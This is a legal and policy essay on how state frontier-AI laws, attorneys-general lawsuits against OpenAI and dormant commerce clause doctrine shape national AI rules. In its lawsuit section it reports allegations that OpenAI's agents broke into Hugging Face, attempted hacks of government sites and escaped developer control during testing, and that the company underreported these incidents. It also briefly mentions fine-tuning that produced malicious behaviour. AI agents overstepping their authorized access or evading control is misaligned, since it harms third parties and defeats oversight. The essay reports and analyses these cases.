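"One state's rule" fits frontier AI less well than it fits car exhaust. California wrote most of the wording, but New York and Illinois enacted it too. If California repealed SB 53 in 2027, New York would still require developers to provide a framework and a report at each model's release.

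Other duties come from other states. California could not loosen the 72-hour deadline, and the audit requirement would disappear if Illinois repealed it. Illinois has only about 4 percent of the national economy, but in the example, selling there would still bring in $200 million a year in profit, far more than an audit is likely to cost. A single mid-sized state can therefore impose a duty that in effect applies nationwide, as long as complying is cheap enough.

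The latest state to act does not always set the terms. New York, for example, retreated toward California's text. Bradford distinguishes between companies choosing to follow a foreign rule everywhere and other governments copying it, and notes that the first often leads to the second, because companies that already comply would rather see the same rule elsewhere than a new one. Both have happened with frontier AI rules within about a year.

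The states setting these rules are best described as a group with a shared text, to which any sufficiently large member can add a clause. This weakens the charge that California governs the country, because elected legislators in three states chose the rules, but residents of the other 47 still had no vote. The group has no procedure for removing a clause that turns out badly, except persuading the state that added it to repeal it.

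### Lawsuits as a second route

Even in a state without a frontier law, the attorney general can ask a judge to apply the state's general law against deceptive or unfair business practices to an AI company. Every state has such a law in some form. Zweifel-Keegan's October 2026 column *A view from DC* described attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. Ten attorneys general sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and some have asked for far more control over development than any of the three state frontier laws provides.

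Florida sued first, in a complaint dated June 1, 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. He asked for permanent orders barring those practices, including misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and barring the collection of data from children under 13 without notice and a parent's verifiable consent. Florida also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. These requests concern how OpenAI sells and runs ChatGPT, and the complaint repeatedly ties the harm to users in Florida. It contains no specific request to halt the development of new models.

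Uthmeier added that request on September 28, in a motion for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. The motion also targets the chatbot's first-person language and techniques that prolong conversations. The halt would last until additional safety measures were in place, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). If OpenAI and the state disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, a judge would decide.

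The motion relies heavily on the actions of OpenAI's own agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. Florida's lawyers also pointed to the company's public support for restraint, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI was pausing the training of its most capable models at the time. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company.

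The request went to a state judge because a federal judge had sent the case back to state court earlier that month. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on a breach of federal law, in this case the children's privacy act. The judge also rejected "complete preemption", the doctrine that a federal statute can take over a subject so thoroughly that state-law claims become federal ones. The ruling settled only which court hears the case, so OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides particular claims.

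On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately but coordinated through the same counsel. The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and endangered children. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages, and court orders that change how ChatGPT works and strengthen user protections. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for that, so an order worded that way could effectively ban the development of such models.

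California's suit, filed on November 16 in San Francisco, concerns OpenAI's conduct in its own laboratories. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which the state alleges involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

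California asks the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and public nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. That amount is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations in a single marketing campaign. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

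Private groups are trying the same approach. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco on November 12, seeking to halt advanced AI development, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

### How far one court's order can reach

A court with authority over OpenAI can order it to do something, or to stop, and can fine it for contempt if it disobeys. An injunction binds the company rather than a territory, so its effect on other states depends on what the judge orders. OpenAI could obey a ban on minors' accounts in Florida by checking users' ages there. If the judge forbade ChatGPT to use first-person language with Floridians, OpenAI would have to choose between changing ChatGPT everywhere and keeping a separate version for Florida. An order against developing new models would affect every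 state, because OpenAI could not offer a model in Ohio that it was forbidden to develop. Giving up its Florida customers would not by itself release OpenAI from the order, which would apply until a court lifted it.

A judge in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 people, could in theory decide when OpenAI can release its next model nationwide, though several legal limits make that unlikely.

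A court first needs jurisdiction over the company for the specific claim. Florida can probably show this for harm that ChatGPT has done to Floridians. In *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Montana's courts to hear a case about a crash in Montana, even though Ford had designed, built and first sold the car elsewhere, because Ford regularly sold that car model in the state. The link is weaker for an AI model that OpenAI has not finished and nobody in Florida has used. California avoids this problem because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

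The Constitution also limits what a state may punish. BMW once had a nationwide policy of telling buyers about repairs to new cars only if the repairs cost more than 3 percent of the price, which matched the strictest state statutes of the time. An Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages to a doctor whose new car BMW had repainted without telling him, and the state's supreme court cut the award to $2 million. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down the reduced award as grossly excessive and said that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI could argue that Florida is trying to change its lawful research in California. Florida could answer that *Gore* concerned punitive damages, and that it wants to prevent harm in Florida from models that OpenAI will certainly sell there.

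The remedy must also fit the violation. If OpenAI deceived customers about safety, a judge can order it to stop deceiving them, but halting its research would go well beyond correcting the deception. A temporary injunction is even harder to get, because the state must show before trial that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm no later judgment could repair. California's request fits its allegations more closely, because the state alleges unsafe testing and wants that testing stopped.

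An order against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic, and a trial judge's ruling in Florida sets no precedent for a court in Kansas. A lawsuit therefore makes a rule for one company's product, which is what Pusateri objected to. The rule also comes from judges who see only the evidence the parties bring them and have no staff to inspect a training run. The attorneys general do have the advantage of relying on long-standing state laws that apply to every business, which Congress might well leave in place even if it displaced the state frontier laws.

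If several courts issued orders, OpenAI would have to meet the strictest order on each point, as it would with state laws. A company in that position has good reason to settle with all the states at once. In 1998, without an act of Congress, the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states and agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a settlement with Meta in August 2026 may have encouraged the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October. A settlement can also include terms that a judge could not impose after a trial, because the company agrees to them. If OpenAI accepted an outside safety monitor for its models in a deal with ten states, customers in the other forty would get the monitored models too.

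## Can a model differ from state to state?

A developer will make a separate model for a state with strict rules only if doing so is cheap enough. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, argues that a second frontier model costs far too much, so a state that regulates how companies develop these models also regulates the models available to the rest of the country. He made this argument to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), and the essay *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* repeats it with a few additions.

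### Frazier's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer trains a frontier model once, and that training run serves the whole country.
2. State rules on development change how the developer carries out the run.
3. The developer cannot confine the change to customers in the state that made the rule.
4. People in other states therefore live under a rule they had no vote on.

Frazier argues that a model trained to one state's requirements will differ from a model trained to another's. Pork producers did not have this problem after the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. A farmer could build roomier pens for only the pigs bound for California, and "a pig is a pig," as Frazier told the subcommittee. According to the essay, training two models, one for the Bay Area and one for everyone else, is "a billion dollar undertaking," and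 laboratories cannot afford 50 training runs, each of which may take several months. Frazier concludes that Congress should govern the development of frontier models and the states should govern their use.

The pork producers argued that they could not easily treat one state separately either. Packers cut each pig into parts for customers in many states, they said, so farms everywhere would need the new pens. Whether AI is different depends on how much a second model costs and which state rules would require one.

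### The price of a second training run

Frazier's testimony cites a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group, that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The largest runs have probably passed that mark early. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, a 2025 model, and used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. On 100,000 of those chips, that would take more than three months. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a run at the same relative scale a year later would cost about $1.7 billion.

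Many frontier models are smaller, though. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns a count of operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their chips can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips reach 25 percent of that speed in practice and rent for $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. The state frontier laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations.

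The same calculation can be done for two other sizes. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

| Size of the run | Operations | Approximate cost of repeating it |
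|---|---|---|
| Threshold that Anthropic recommends | 10^25 | $22 million |
| Threshold in the state frontier laws | 10^26 | $225 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10^26 | $2.1 billion |

These figures are rough, and at the ends of Denain and Wu's ranges they would be about half or two and a half times as large. Newer chips lower the cost of each operation, while reinforcement learning raises it because it uses chips less efficiently. Still, two training runs add up to Frazier's billion dollars only if each costs about $500 million, roughly what xAI spent on Grok 4. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Anthropic could probably have trained any one of those twice for well under a billion dollars.

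A second training run also costs much less than developing the first model did. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, most of which the company would not have to repeat.

Time is a harder obstacle. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It calculates that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. A developer that trained California's model after the national one would deliver it months late, perhaps when the national model was due for replacement. Training both at once would avoid the delay but take twice as many chips.

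These costs determine how far a rule on training spreads. If a developer makes 14 percent of its sales in California and trains one model a year, a separate $225 million run makes sense only if following California's rule nationwide would cut its yearly profit by more than about $260 million. For a model the size of Astra, the threshold is about $2.5 billion. Most developers would follow a rule nationwide if it cost less than that, as Frazier predicts.

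Frazier's scenario of 50 training runs is much less likely, because one run that meets the strictest state's rule can serve every state. A developer that wanted an unrestricted model for the other states would need two runs. More than two could be necessary only if rules about training contradicted each other, and no state has yet enacted a rule about training for frontier models.

### Where a developer can make two versions

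A developer also has cheaper ways to make a second version than starting again.

| Part of the work | Can it vary by state? | How | Cost of varying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Only with a second run | Train another base model | Tens of millions to billions of dollars, and months |
| Later training | Yes | Train two versions from one base | Low for a short adjustment, high for a full round of reinforcement learning |
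| Safety testing | Only in part | Run extra tests for one state; test each version separately | Staff, computing and possibly a later release |
| Security of the weights | No | Every copy needs the same protection | Does not apply |
| Release date | Yes | Open the service later in one state | Lost sales during the delay |
| Filters | Yes | Turn them on for users in the state | Low once the filter exists |
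| System instructions | Yes | Add text to conversations from the state | Very low, apart from testing |
| Features | Yes | Turn them off for users in the state | Low, plus any lost sales |
| Published documents | Yes, but there is little reason to | Post another version | Very low |

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, comes closest to Frazier's description. If a developer leaves papers on virus engineering out of the training text, every version it builds from that model starts without them. The developer could add them later for customers in other states, but this may not work as well as including them from the start.

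A developer can pretrain one base model and then train two copies of it differently. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Much of what a legislature might want to change, such as which requests a chatbot refuses, therefore comes from this stage. Companies already adapt models for particular customers. Denain and Wu think that any unreleased models AI companies sold directly to customers were probably public base models with a small amount of extra training. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for US national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material.

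Frazier's choice between one model and two complete training runs leaves out this middle course, which may become more expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described evidence that progress was shifting from larger pretraining runs toward other methods, such as reasoning. If a developer spends more of its budget on reinforcement learning, a rule that affects that whole stage will cost more to confine to one state, but a rule that requires only a short adjustment at the end will not.

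A second objection is that subtle changes in training can have lasting side effects on a model's behavior, as Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in an article published by the R Street Institute, a think tank. There is good evidence for this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code and found that it also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

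If a developer adjusts its model for California and sells that version everywhere, a side effect of the adjustment also reaches users in Ohio. Making a separate version for California confines the side effect to that version, but the developer must then repeat its safety tests, because results for the national version may not hold for the California one. Those tests may cost more than the adjustment itself.

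If California required an additional test for cyberattack skills, the result would apply in every state that uses the same model. The test would not change the model unless the developer acted on the result. Customers in other states might pay slightly more or wait slightly longer, but they would also benefit if the test exposed a serious fault.

A rule on securing model weights is the clearest case of a rule that a developer cannot confine to one state. The weights are a file, and every copy contains the same model. If a company guarded its California copy closely but left another on a poorly protected server in Texas, a thief would take the Texas copy. A state's security rule must therefore cover every copy to be useful. Frazier's third step holds here, but a customer in Ohio would get the same answers however well the model was guarded.

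### Location checks and feature switches

The case for state-by-state compliance relies on controls applied just before a model reaches its user. The Harvard Law Review essay on executive preemption argues that online companies can now use location checks, identity verification, feature switches and access controls to follow different state rules. The essay contrasts this with the early internet, when publishers often could not tell where their readers were, and says that burdens courts once thought excessive may now be minor. It adds that AI companies already adapt their products to privacy and consumer laws around the world.

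A developer can comply with rules about use and access state by state. If Illinois required parental consent for minors' accounts, a developer could check where users were and ask for consent only in Illinois. It could also put a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers, between the model and users in Illinois. Or it could add a paragraph for those users to the system instructions, the hidden text that tells a model how to behave in a conversation. None of these changes affects the model's weights, so the same model can answer someone in Illinois with the filter and someone in Ohio without it.

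The essay does not discuss training or the security of weights. A location check does not help with either, because the developer has already trained the model and stored its weights by the time a user in Illinois logs in.

Companies have often changed AI services by place:

- Italy, 2023. After the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. It restored the service with an age check and new privacy notices.
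- The European Union, 2023. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data regulator asked for more information about privacy.
- The European Union, 2024 and 2025. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February.
- Illinois and Texas, 2018. Google left both states out when it launched a feature that matched people's selfies to museum portraits. Both have strict laws on biometric data, such as scans of faces.

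In these cases the companies changed the release date, the access or the features and did not train a new base model for the place concerned. This supports the essay's argument, because a company that can hold a product back from one place can obey a local rule without imposing it elsewhere. It also gives some support to Frazier's argument, since a company that faces a difficult rule may make the people there wait. But if a California law makes only Californians wait, they can vote out the legislators who passed it, and Frazier's fourth step fails because nobody in another state bears the delay.

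The American cases also show how location checks can fail. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 over an age-verification law, some people in other states lost access too, because their phone companies routed their traffic through Mississippi. Users in a blocked state can also evade the check by connecting through a server in another state.

Business customers pose a larger problem. When an Ohio company builds a tutoring app on a frontier model, the developer sees requests from the company's servers and may not know that a pupil is in California. The developer could require its business customers by contract to check and report users' locations, but it would then depend on thousands of them to do so correctly.

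Location checks stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model anywhere and remove the filters. Meta's only way to restrict the versions of Llama 3.2 that interpret images, released in September 2024, was a license that excluded people and companies based in the EU. To comply with a state rule on such a model, the developer would have to build the required behavior into the weights for everyone or use a license to forbid downloads in that state.

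### Whether the current duties change the model

Frazier's second step is the weakest when applied to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. A developer can publish a safety framework, report an incident, file a statement of ownership, protect a whistleblower and undergo the Illinois audit without altering its model.

The laws could still influence a model indirectly. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the auditor discovers that it skipped the test. The developer then runs the test, finds a danger and retrains the model. Ohioans would get the retrained model. But the change would come from the developer's own promise and from a real fault that it might have wanted to fix anyway.

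A developer must publish the release report by the time it releases the model, so an unfinished report would delay the release in states that require one. The developer could still release the model first in other states.

Frazier and Thierer describe the California and New York laws as requiring disclosures, risk assessments and transparency. They do not claim that either law requires a second training run, and they concede that some AI regulations may leave the national product unchanged, though they think these are hard to distinguish from regulations that would change it. They object to these two laws because they think California and New York should not set national standards for laboratories outside their borders. This objection is about authority, so it would apply even if compliance cost nothing.

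### Duties that would change it

Stricter state rules could fit Frazier's argument much better, depending on which stage they regulate and whether the developer can meet them for one state alone.

| Possible state duty | Can the developer confine it to the state? | Effect on a customer in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep texts on dangerous biology out of pretraining | Only with a second run | A model that knows less biology, if there is one run |
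| Pause the development of new models | No | A later model |
| Protect all copies of the weights to a set standard | No | The same answers, perhaps at a higher price |
| Train the model to refuse certain requests | Yes, with separate later training | None, if the developer makes two versions |
| Block certain answers to people in the state | Yes, with a filter | None |
| Pass a safety test before release in the state | Yes, with a later release there | None, unless the developer waits to release everywhere at once |
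| Pass a safety test before release anywhere | No | A later model |

Small differences in a law's wording can determine whether the model itself has to change. If a law bars a chatbot from giving Californians instructions for making nerve gas, the developer can comply by adding a filter. If the law requires the developer to train the model to refuse, the developer must make a second version or change the one it has. A filter would not have satisfied the pre-training protections in the vetoed SB 1047, nor would it satisfy the halt on new OpenAI models that Florida wants. It might or might not satisfy California's planned "mandatory safety standards", depending on what the legislature writes.

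A state legislature could avoid affecting other states by passing only rules that developers can apply only within that state. This often works well for consumer protection, since a limit on children's accounts in Illinois protects children in Illinois. It works badly for catastrophic risks. If California required a filter only for Californians, someone in Nevada could use the unfiltered model to design a virus that could spread to California. A state that fears such an attack has good reason to want safeguards on every copy of the model, but a rule requiring them would also affect other states.

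## When a state law reaches beyond the state's borders

A state law does not violate the Constitution merely because it affects people in other states. In a dormant commerce clause challenge, a court asks whether the law favors the state's own businesses, whether it controls conduct elsewhere, and whether it fails Pike balancing. The state frontier laws easily pass the favoritism test. Some possible rules would be more vulnerable to the objection that they control conduct elsewhere, depending mainly on whether they apply to sales inside the state or to training outside it.

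### Favoring local companies

Judges call a law discriminatory if it helps local businesses by burdening out-of-state competitors. In the US Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch described the rule against such laws as the "very core" of the dormant commerce clause.

California, New York and Illinois classify developers by computation and revenue, regardless of where they are headquartered. If anything, California's law falls hardest on California companies. New York and Illinois impose their duties mostly on outsiders, but that does not make their laws discriminatory. An Illinois company that crossed the thresholds in SB 315 would need the same yearly audit as OpenAI. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers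 of its own and so only outside companies had to give up their stations. The Court ruled this way partly because gas station chains from other states could still compete in Maryland if they did not produce oil.

The Illinois audit would be unconstitutional if it applied only to developers based in other states. A less obvious violation would be a New York law that made every developer run its safety tests in a New York data center. It would apply to all companies equally, but it would force out-of-state developers to move work into New York. The Supreme Court rejected a similar requirement in *Pike*, where Arizona's order to pack melons locally would have made the grower build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need.

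Even opponents of state AI laws rarely argue that the laws discriminate against out-of-state companies. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) concede that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate, but they suspect that some large local companies support heavy rules to hold back challengers from other states. A court would need evidence of that motive, and the state frontier laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies.

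### Milk, shares and beer

The rule against extraterritoriality began with a dispute over milk prices during the Depression. New York had set minimum prices that dealers had to pay dairy farmers. G.A.F. Seelig, a dealer in New York City, bought about 200 large cans of milk a day in Vermont for less than the minimum. New York refused to license the company unless it promised not to sell milk it had bought below New York's price. Other states supplied about 30 percent of the milk in and around the city, and New York did not want their cheaper milk to undercut its own farmers.

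The US Supreme Court sided with the dealer in *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935). Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that New York had "no power to project its legislation into Vermont" by regulating what farmers there were paid. New York had also argued that poorly paid farmers would neglect hygiene. Cardozo replied that the state could demand health certificates from Vermont farms and turn away milk produced without the necessary safeguards, but could not set Vermont's prices for that purpose. Requiring a safety test for an AI model is much closer to requiring a health certificate than to setting a price.

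The next case concerned a takeover. In 1979 MITE, a company based in Connecticut, offered $28 a share for all the stock of Chicago Rivet & Machine. An Illinois law required bidders to register with the state 20 days before making such an offer. The secretary of state could then hold a hearing, with no deadline for finishing it, and block an offer he considered unfair. The law applied to any company if Illinois residents owned 10 percent of the shares the bidder wanted, even if the company was based elsewhere. Illinois could therefore stop a buyer in Connecticut from buying shares from someone in Ohio.

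In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law. A majority found that it failed Pike balancing. Four justices added that Illinois was directly regulating transactions wholly outside the state.

In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer sellers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. Under the law, a brewer charging $20 a case in Connecticut could not lower its Massachusetts price to $16 without also cutting its Connecticut price. The Court had struck down a similar New York liquor law three years earlier.

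Connecticut's law openly discriminated by applying only to companies that sold across state lines. But in *Healy*, the Court also wrote much more broadly, condemning laws with the "practical effect" of controlling commerce wholly outside the state. Taken literally, that language could invalidate any state rule that companies find cheapest to follow nationwide.

### Why the pork rule survived

The Supreme Court refused to take them literally in *Ross*. The case concerned Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of California voters approved in November 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and from the immediate offspring of those pigs. The ban applies wherever the farm is.

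Almost all the affected farms are in other states. According to The Regulatory Review's *For Now, Court Is Cool with California in Charge* (2023), California consumes roughly 13 percent of the nation's pork and imports about 99.9 percent of the pork its residents eat. Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed Iowa, Minnesota, Illinois, Indiana and North Carolina among the main producers. The industry estimated that farmers would have to invest $290 million to $348 million and that each pig would cost about $13, or 9.2 percent, more to produce. Out-of-state companies would initially bear most of the cost.

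Two farm groups sued. They conceded that Proposition 12 treated California's few pig farmers the same as those in other states, so they could not claim discrimination. They argued instead that, under *Baldwin*, *Healy* and the New York liquor case, a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states.

All nine justices rejected that rule. Gorsuch read the old cases as rulings against protectionism. New York had deprived Vermont farmers of their price advantage, and the liquor and beer laws had stopped outside companies from competing on price. California had not taken any such advantage from pig farmers in Iowa.

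Gorsuch also considered which other laws the proposed rule would invalidate. A state's income tax may lead people to move away, and its pollution limits may lead a manufacturer to build in another state. Libel, securities and franchise laws all influence what companies do elsewhere, and state quarantine and inspection laws have done so since the country's founding. If influence on other states were enough to invalidate a law, courts could strike down most state laws and would have no principled way to choose among them.

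Proposition 12 regulates only the pork that companies choose to sell in California. Gorsuch wrote that companies that sell in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States". The justices disagreed about Pike balancing, but a majority upheld the dismissal of the farm groups' case.

Kavanaugh, who joined in rejecting the proposed rule, still thought that California was in effect regulating pig farms throughout the country. He warned that other states might follow its example, perhaps by banning goods made by workers who earned less than $20 an hour. His worry is reasonable, and it applies to frontier AI at least as well as to pork. Gorsuch answered that Congress could pass a national rule for pig farms and had so far declined to, despite the industry's repeated requests.

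The decision badly weakens the argument that a state frontier law is invalid because it has become a de facto national standard. Even if Frazier is right that California's rule reaches Ohio because developers can afford only one model, that effect alone does not make the rule extraterritorial. Frazier also has a broader constitutional theory based on the equality of the states.

### What remains forbidden

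A state still may not tie prices within its borders to prices charged elsewhere, as Connecticut did with beer. Gorsuch also left *Edgar v. MITE* standing. He distinguished it from the pork case because Illinois had directly regulated out-of-state transactions among people with no connection to Illinois. He gave older examples of the same limit, including that a state cannot exempt investments from the taxes another state imposes on its own residents. A state also cannot prosecute an outsider for something done elsewhere that neither caused harm inside the state nor was meant to.

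Lawyers disagree about how much of the extraterritoriality test remains. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, conclude that it is no longer a separate test under the dormant commerce clause, which leaves only discrimination and Pike balancing. Arnold & Porter is more cautious in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for a group that represents start-ups. The firm accepts that effects in other states are not enough to invalidate a law, but considers the law unsettled where a state directly regulates outside conduct that has some effect inside the state.

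The cautious reading fits Gorsuch's opinion better. He explained why the facts of *MITE* were different, and he said that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins. Goldsmith and Volokh may still be right that the limit comes from another part of the Constitution, and Gorsuch mentioned the Due Process Clause as one possibility. The source of the limit would matter if Congress wanted to let states regulate training nationwide, because Congress can lift the limits of the dormant commerce clause but cannot waive due process.

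### Minnesota's drug prices

Two years after *Ross*, a challenge based on extraterritoriality still succeeded in a federal appeals court. The Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025) concerned a 2023 Minnesota law against excessive price increases on generic and other off-patent drugs. A manufacturer broke the law if it raised a drug's price by more than a set amount and the drug eventually reached a consumer in Minnesota.

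Manufacturers usually sell these drugs in bulk to national wholesalers rather than directly to Minnesotans. The wholesalers resell to pharmacies and hospitals, and the manufacturers do not control where the drugs end up. Neither the manufacturers in the suit nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. Minnesota conceded that a Colorado manufacturer could face a penalty for the price it charged a New Jersey wholesaler if the drugs later turned up in Minnesota.

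Because of that concession, the court ruled on June 12, 2025, that Minnesota was probably violating the Constitution by controlling the price of sales wholly outside the state. Minnesota argued that after *Ross* courts should presume a law valid if it does not discriminate. The judges replied that Gorsuch had not overturned the price cases and had claimed to "say nothing new". They also compared Minnesota's law with the Illinois takeover law in *MITE*.

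Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported that the full court declined to reconsider in a two-sentence order on August 1 that gave no explanation. In November the parties agreed on a final judgment. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025) permanently bars the state from using the law against the trade group's members over sales outside Minnesota. It does not stop the state from applying the law to sales inside Minnesota.

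Other courts have split over similar laws. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a federal appeals court struck down Maryland's law in 2018, but a federal trial judge in Illinois refused to block that state's law in 2025. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes the Minnesota decision as one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritoriality since *Ross*.

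Opponents of state AI laws cite the decision because it preserved the doctrine without requiring proof of discrimination. It also involved a supply chain much like the one for AI models. A developer in Seattle might license a model to a company in Texas, whose app reaches somebody in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the RAISE Act could make the Seattle developer liable even if it had never dealt with a New York company, because the act covers models "deployed" or "operating" in the state. They say the same of a developer that publishes its model's weights, even if its license forbids use in New York.

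This is a real problem for a developer with no business in New York, but a much smaller one for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which sell directly to New Yorkers. The state frontier laws also do not set prices or dictate the terms of a contract between a Seattle developer and a Texas customer. Arnold & Porter considers it uncertain whether the Minnesota reasoning applies to anything except prices. The Eighth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, which do not include California, New York or Illinois.

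### Online services and the location of users

State laws regulating the internet once seemed bound to reach beyond the state's borders. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge in New York blocked a state law against certain pornographic internet communications that were harmful to minors. The judge reasoned that a publisher could not keep people in any one state from visiting its website, so a publisher in Oregon would have to obey New York's law even if all its readers were in Oregon. The judge ruled that the law also failed Pike balancing for the same reason.

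The technical premise is weaker now. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that websites routinely identify users' locations to sell advertising, detect fraud, set prices and comply with local laws. In a 2014 case they cite, an appeals court saw no violation in a California law requiring captions on online video, because CNN could limit the captions to viewers in California. They defend only laws that excuse a company if it makes reasonable efforts to keep forbidden material out of the state, since no location check works perfectly.

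The Supreme Court considered how technology had changed in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography websites to verify users' ages. That was a First Amendment case and settled nothing about the commerce clause. The Harvard Law Review essay on executive preemption still treats it as a sign that courts will no longer assume, as the judge in *Pataki* did, that an online service must be the same everywhere. The inference is sound for rules about who can use a chatbot and what it shows them.

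Training is different because a developer cannot limit the effects of a pretraining rule to one state's users without a second training run. An opponent of such a rule could fairly argue that the factual premise of *Pataki* still holds for training. But the judge in *Pataki* also relied on the legal premise that a state law is invalid if it forces companies to change what they do in other states, which the Supreme Court rejected in the pork case.

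### Three hypothetical laws

Suppose California passed three separate laws:

- The safety-plan law: publish a safety plan if you sell a frontier model here.
- The testing law: do not sell a frontier model here if you trained it without test X.
- The permit law: do not train a frontier model anywhere without California's permit.

None of the three discriminates against out-of-state companies, as long as California treats its own companies the same way. The table gives the likely result under extraterritoriality alone, leaving aside Pike balancing and the First Amendment.

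| Developer | Safety-plan law | Testing law | Permit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in San Francisco, trains in Texas, sells in California | Valid | Probably valid | Uncertain |
| Based in Texas, trains there, sells in California | Valid | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
| Based in Texas, sells only to an Ohio company whose app reaches California | Uncertain, if the law covers the app | Uncertain, if the law covers the app | Probably invalid |
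| Based in Texas, with no link to California | Does not apply | Does not apply | Invalid |

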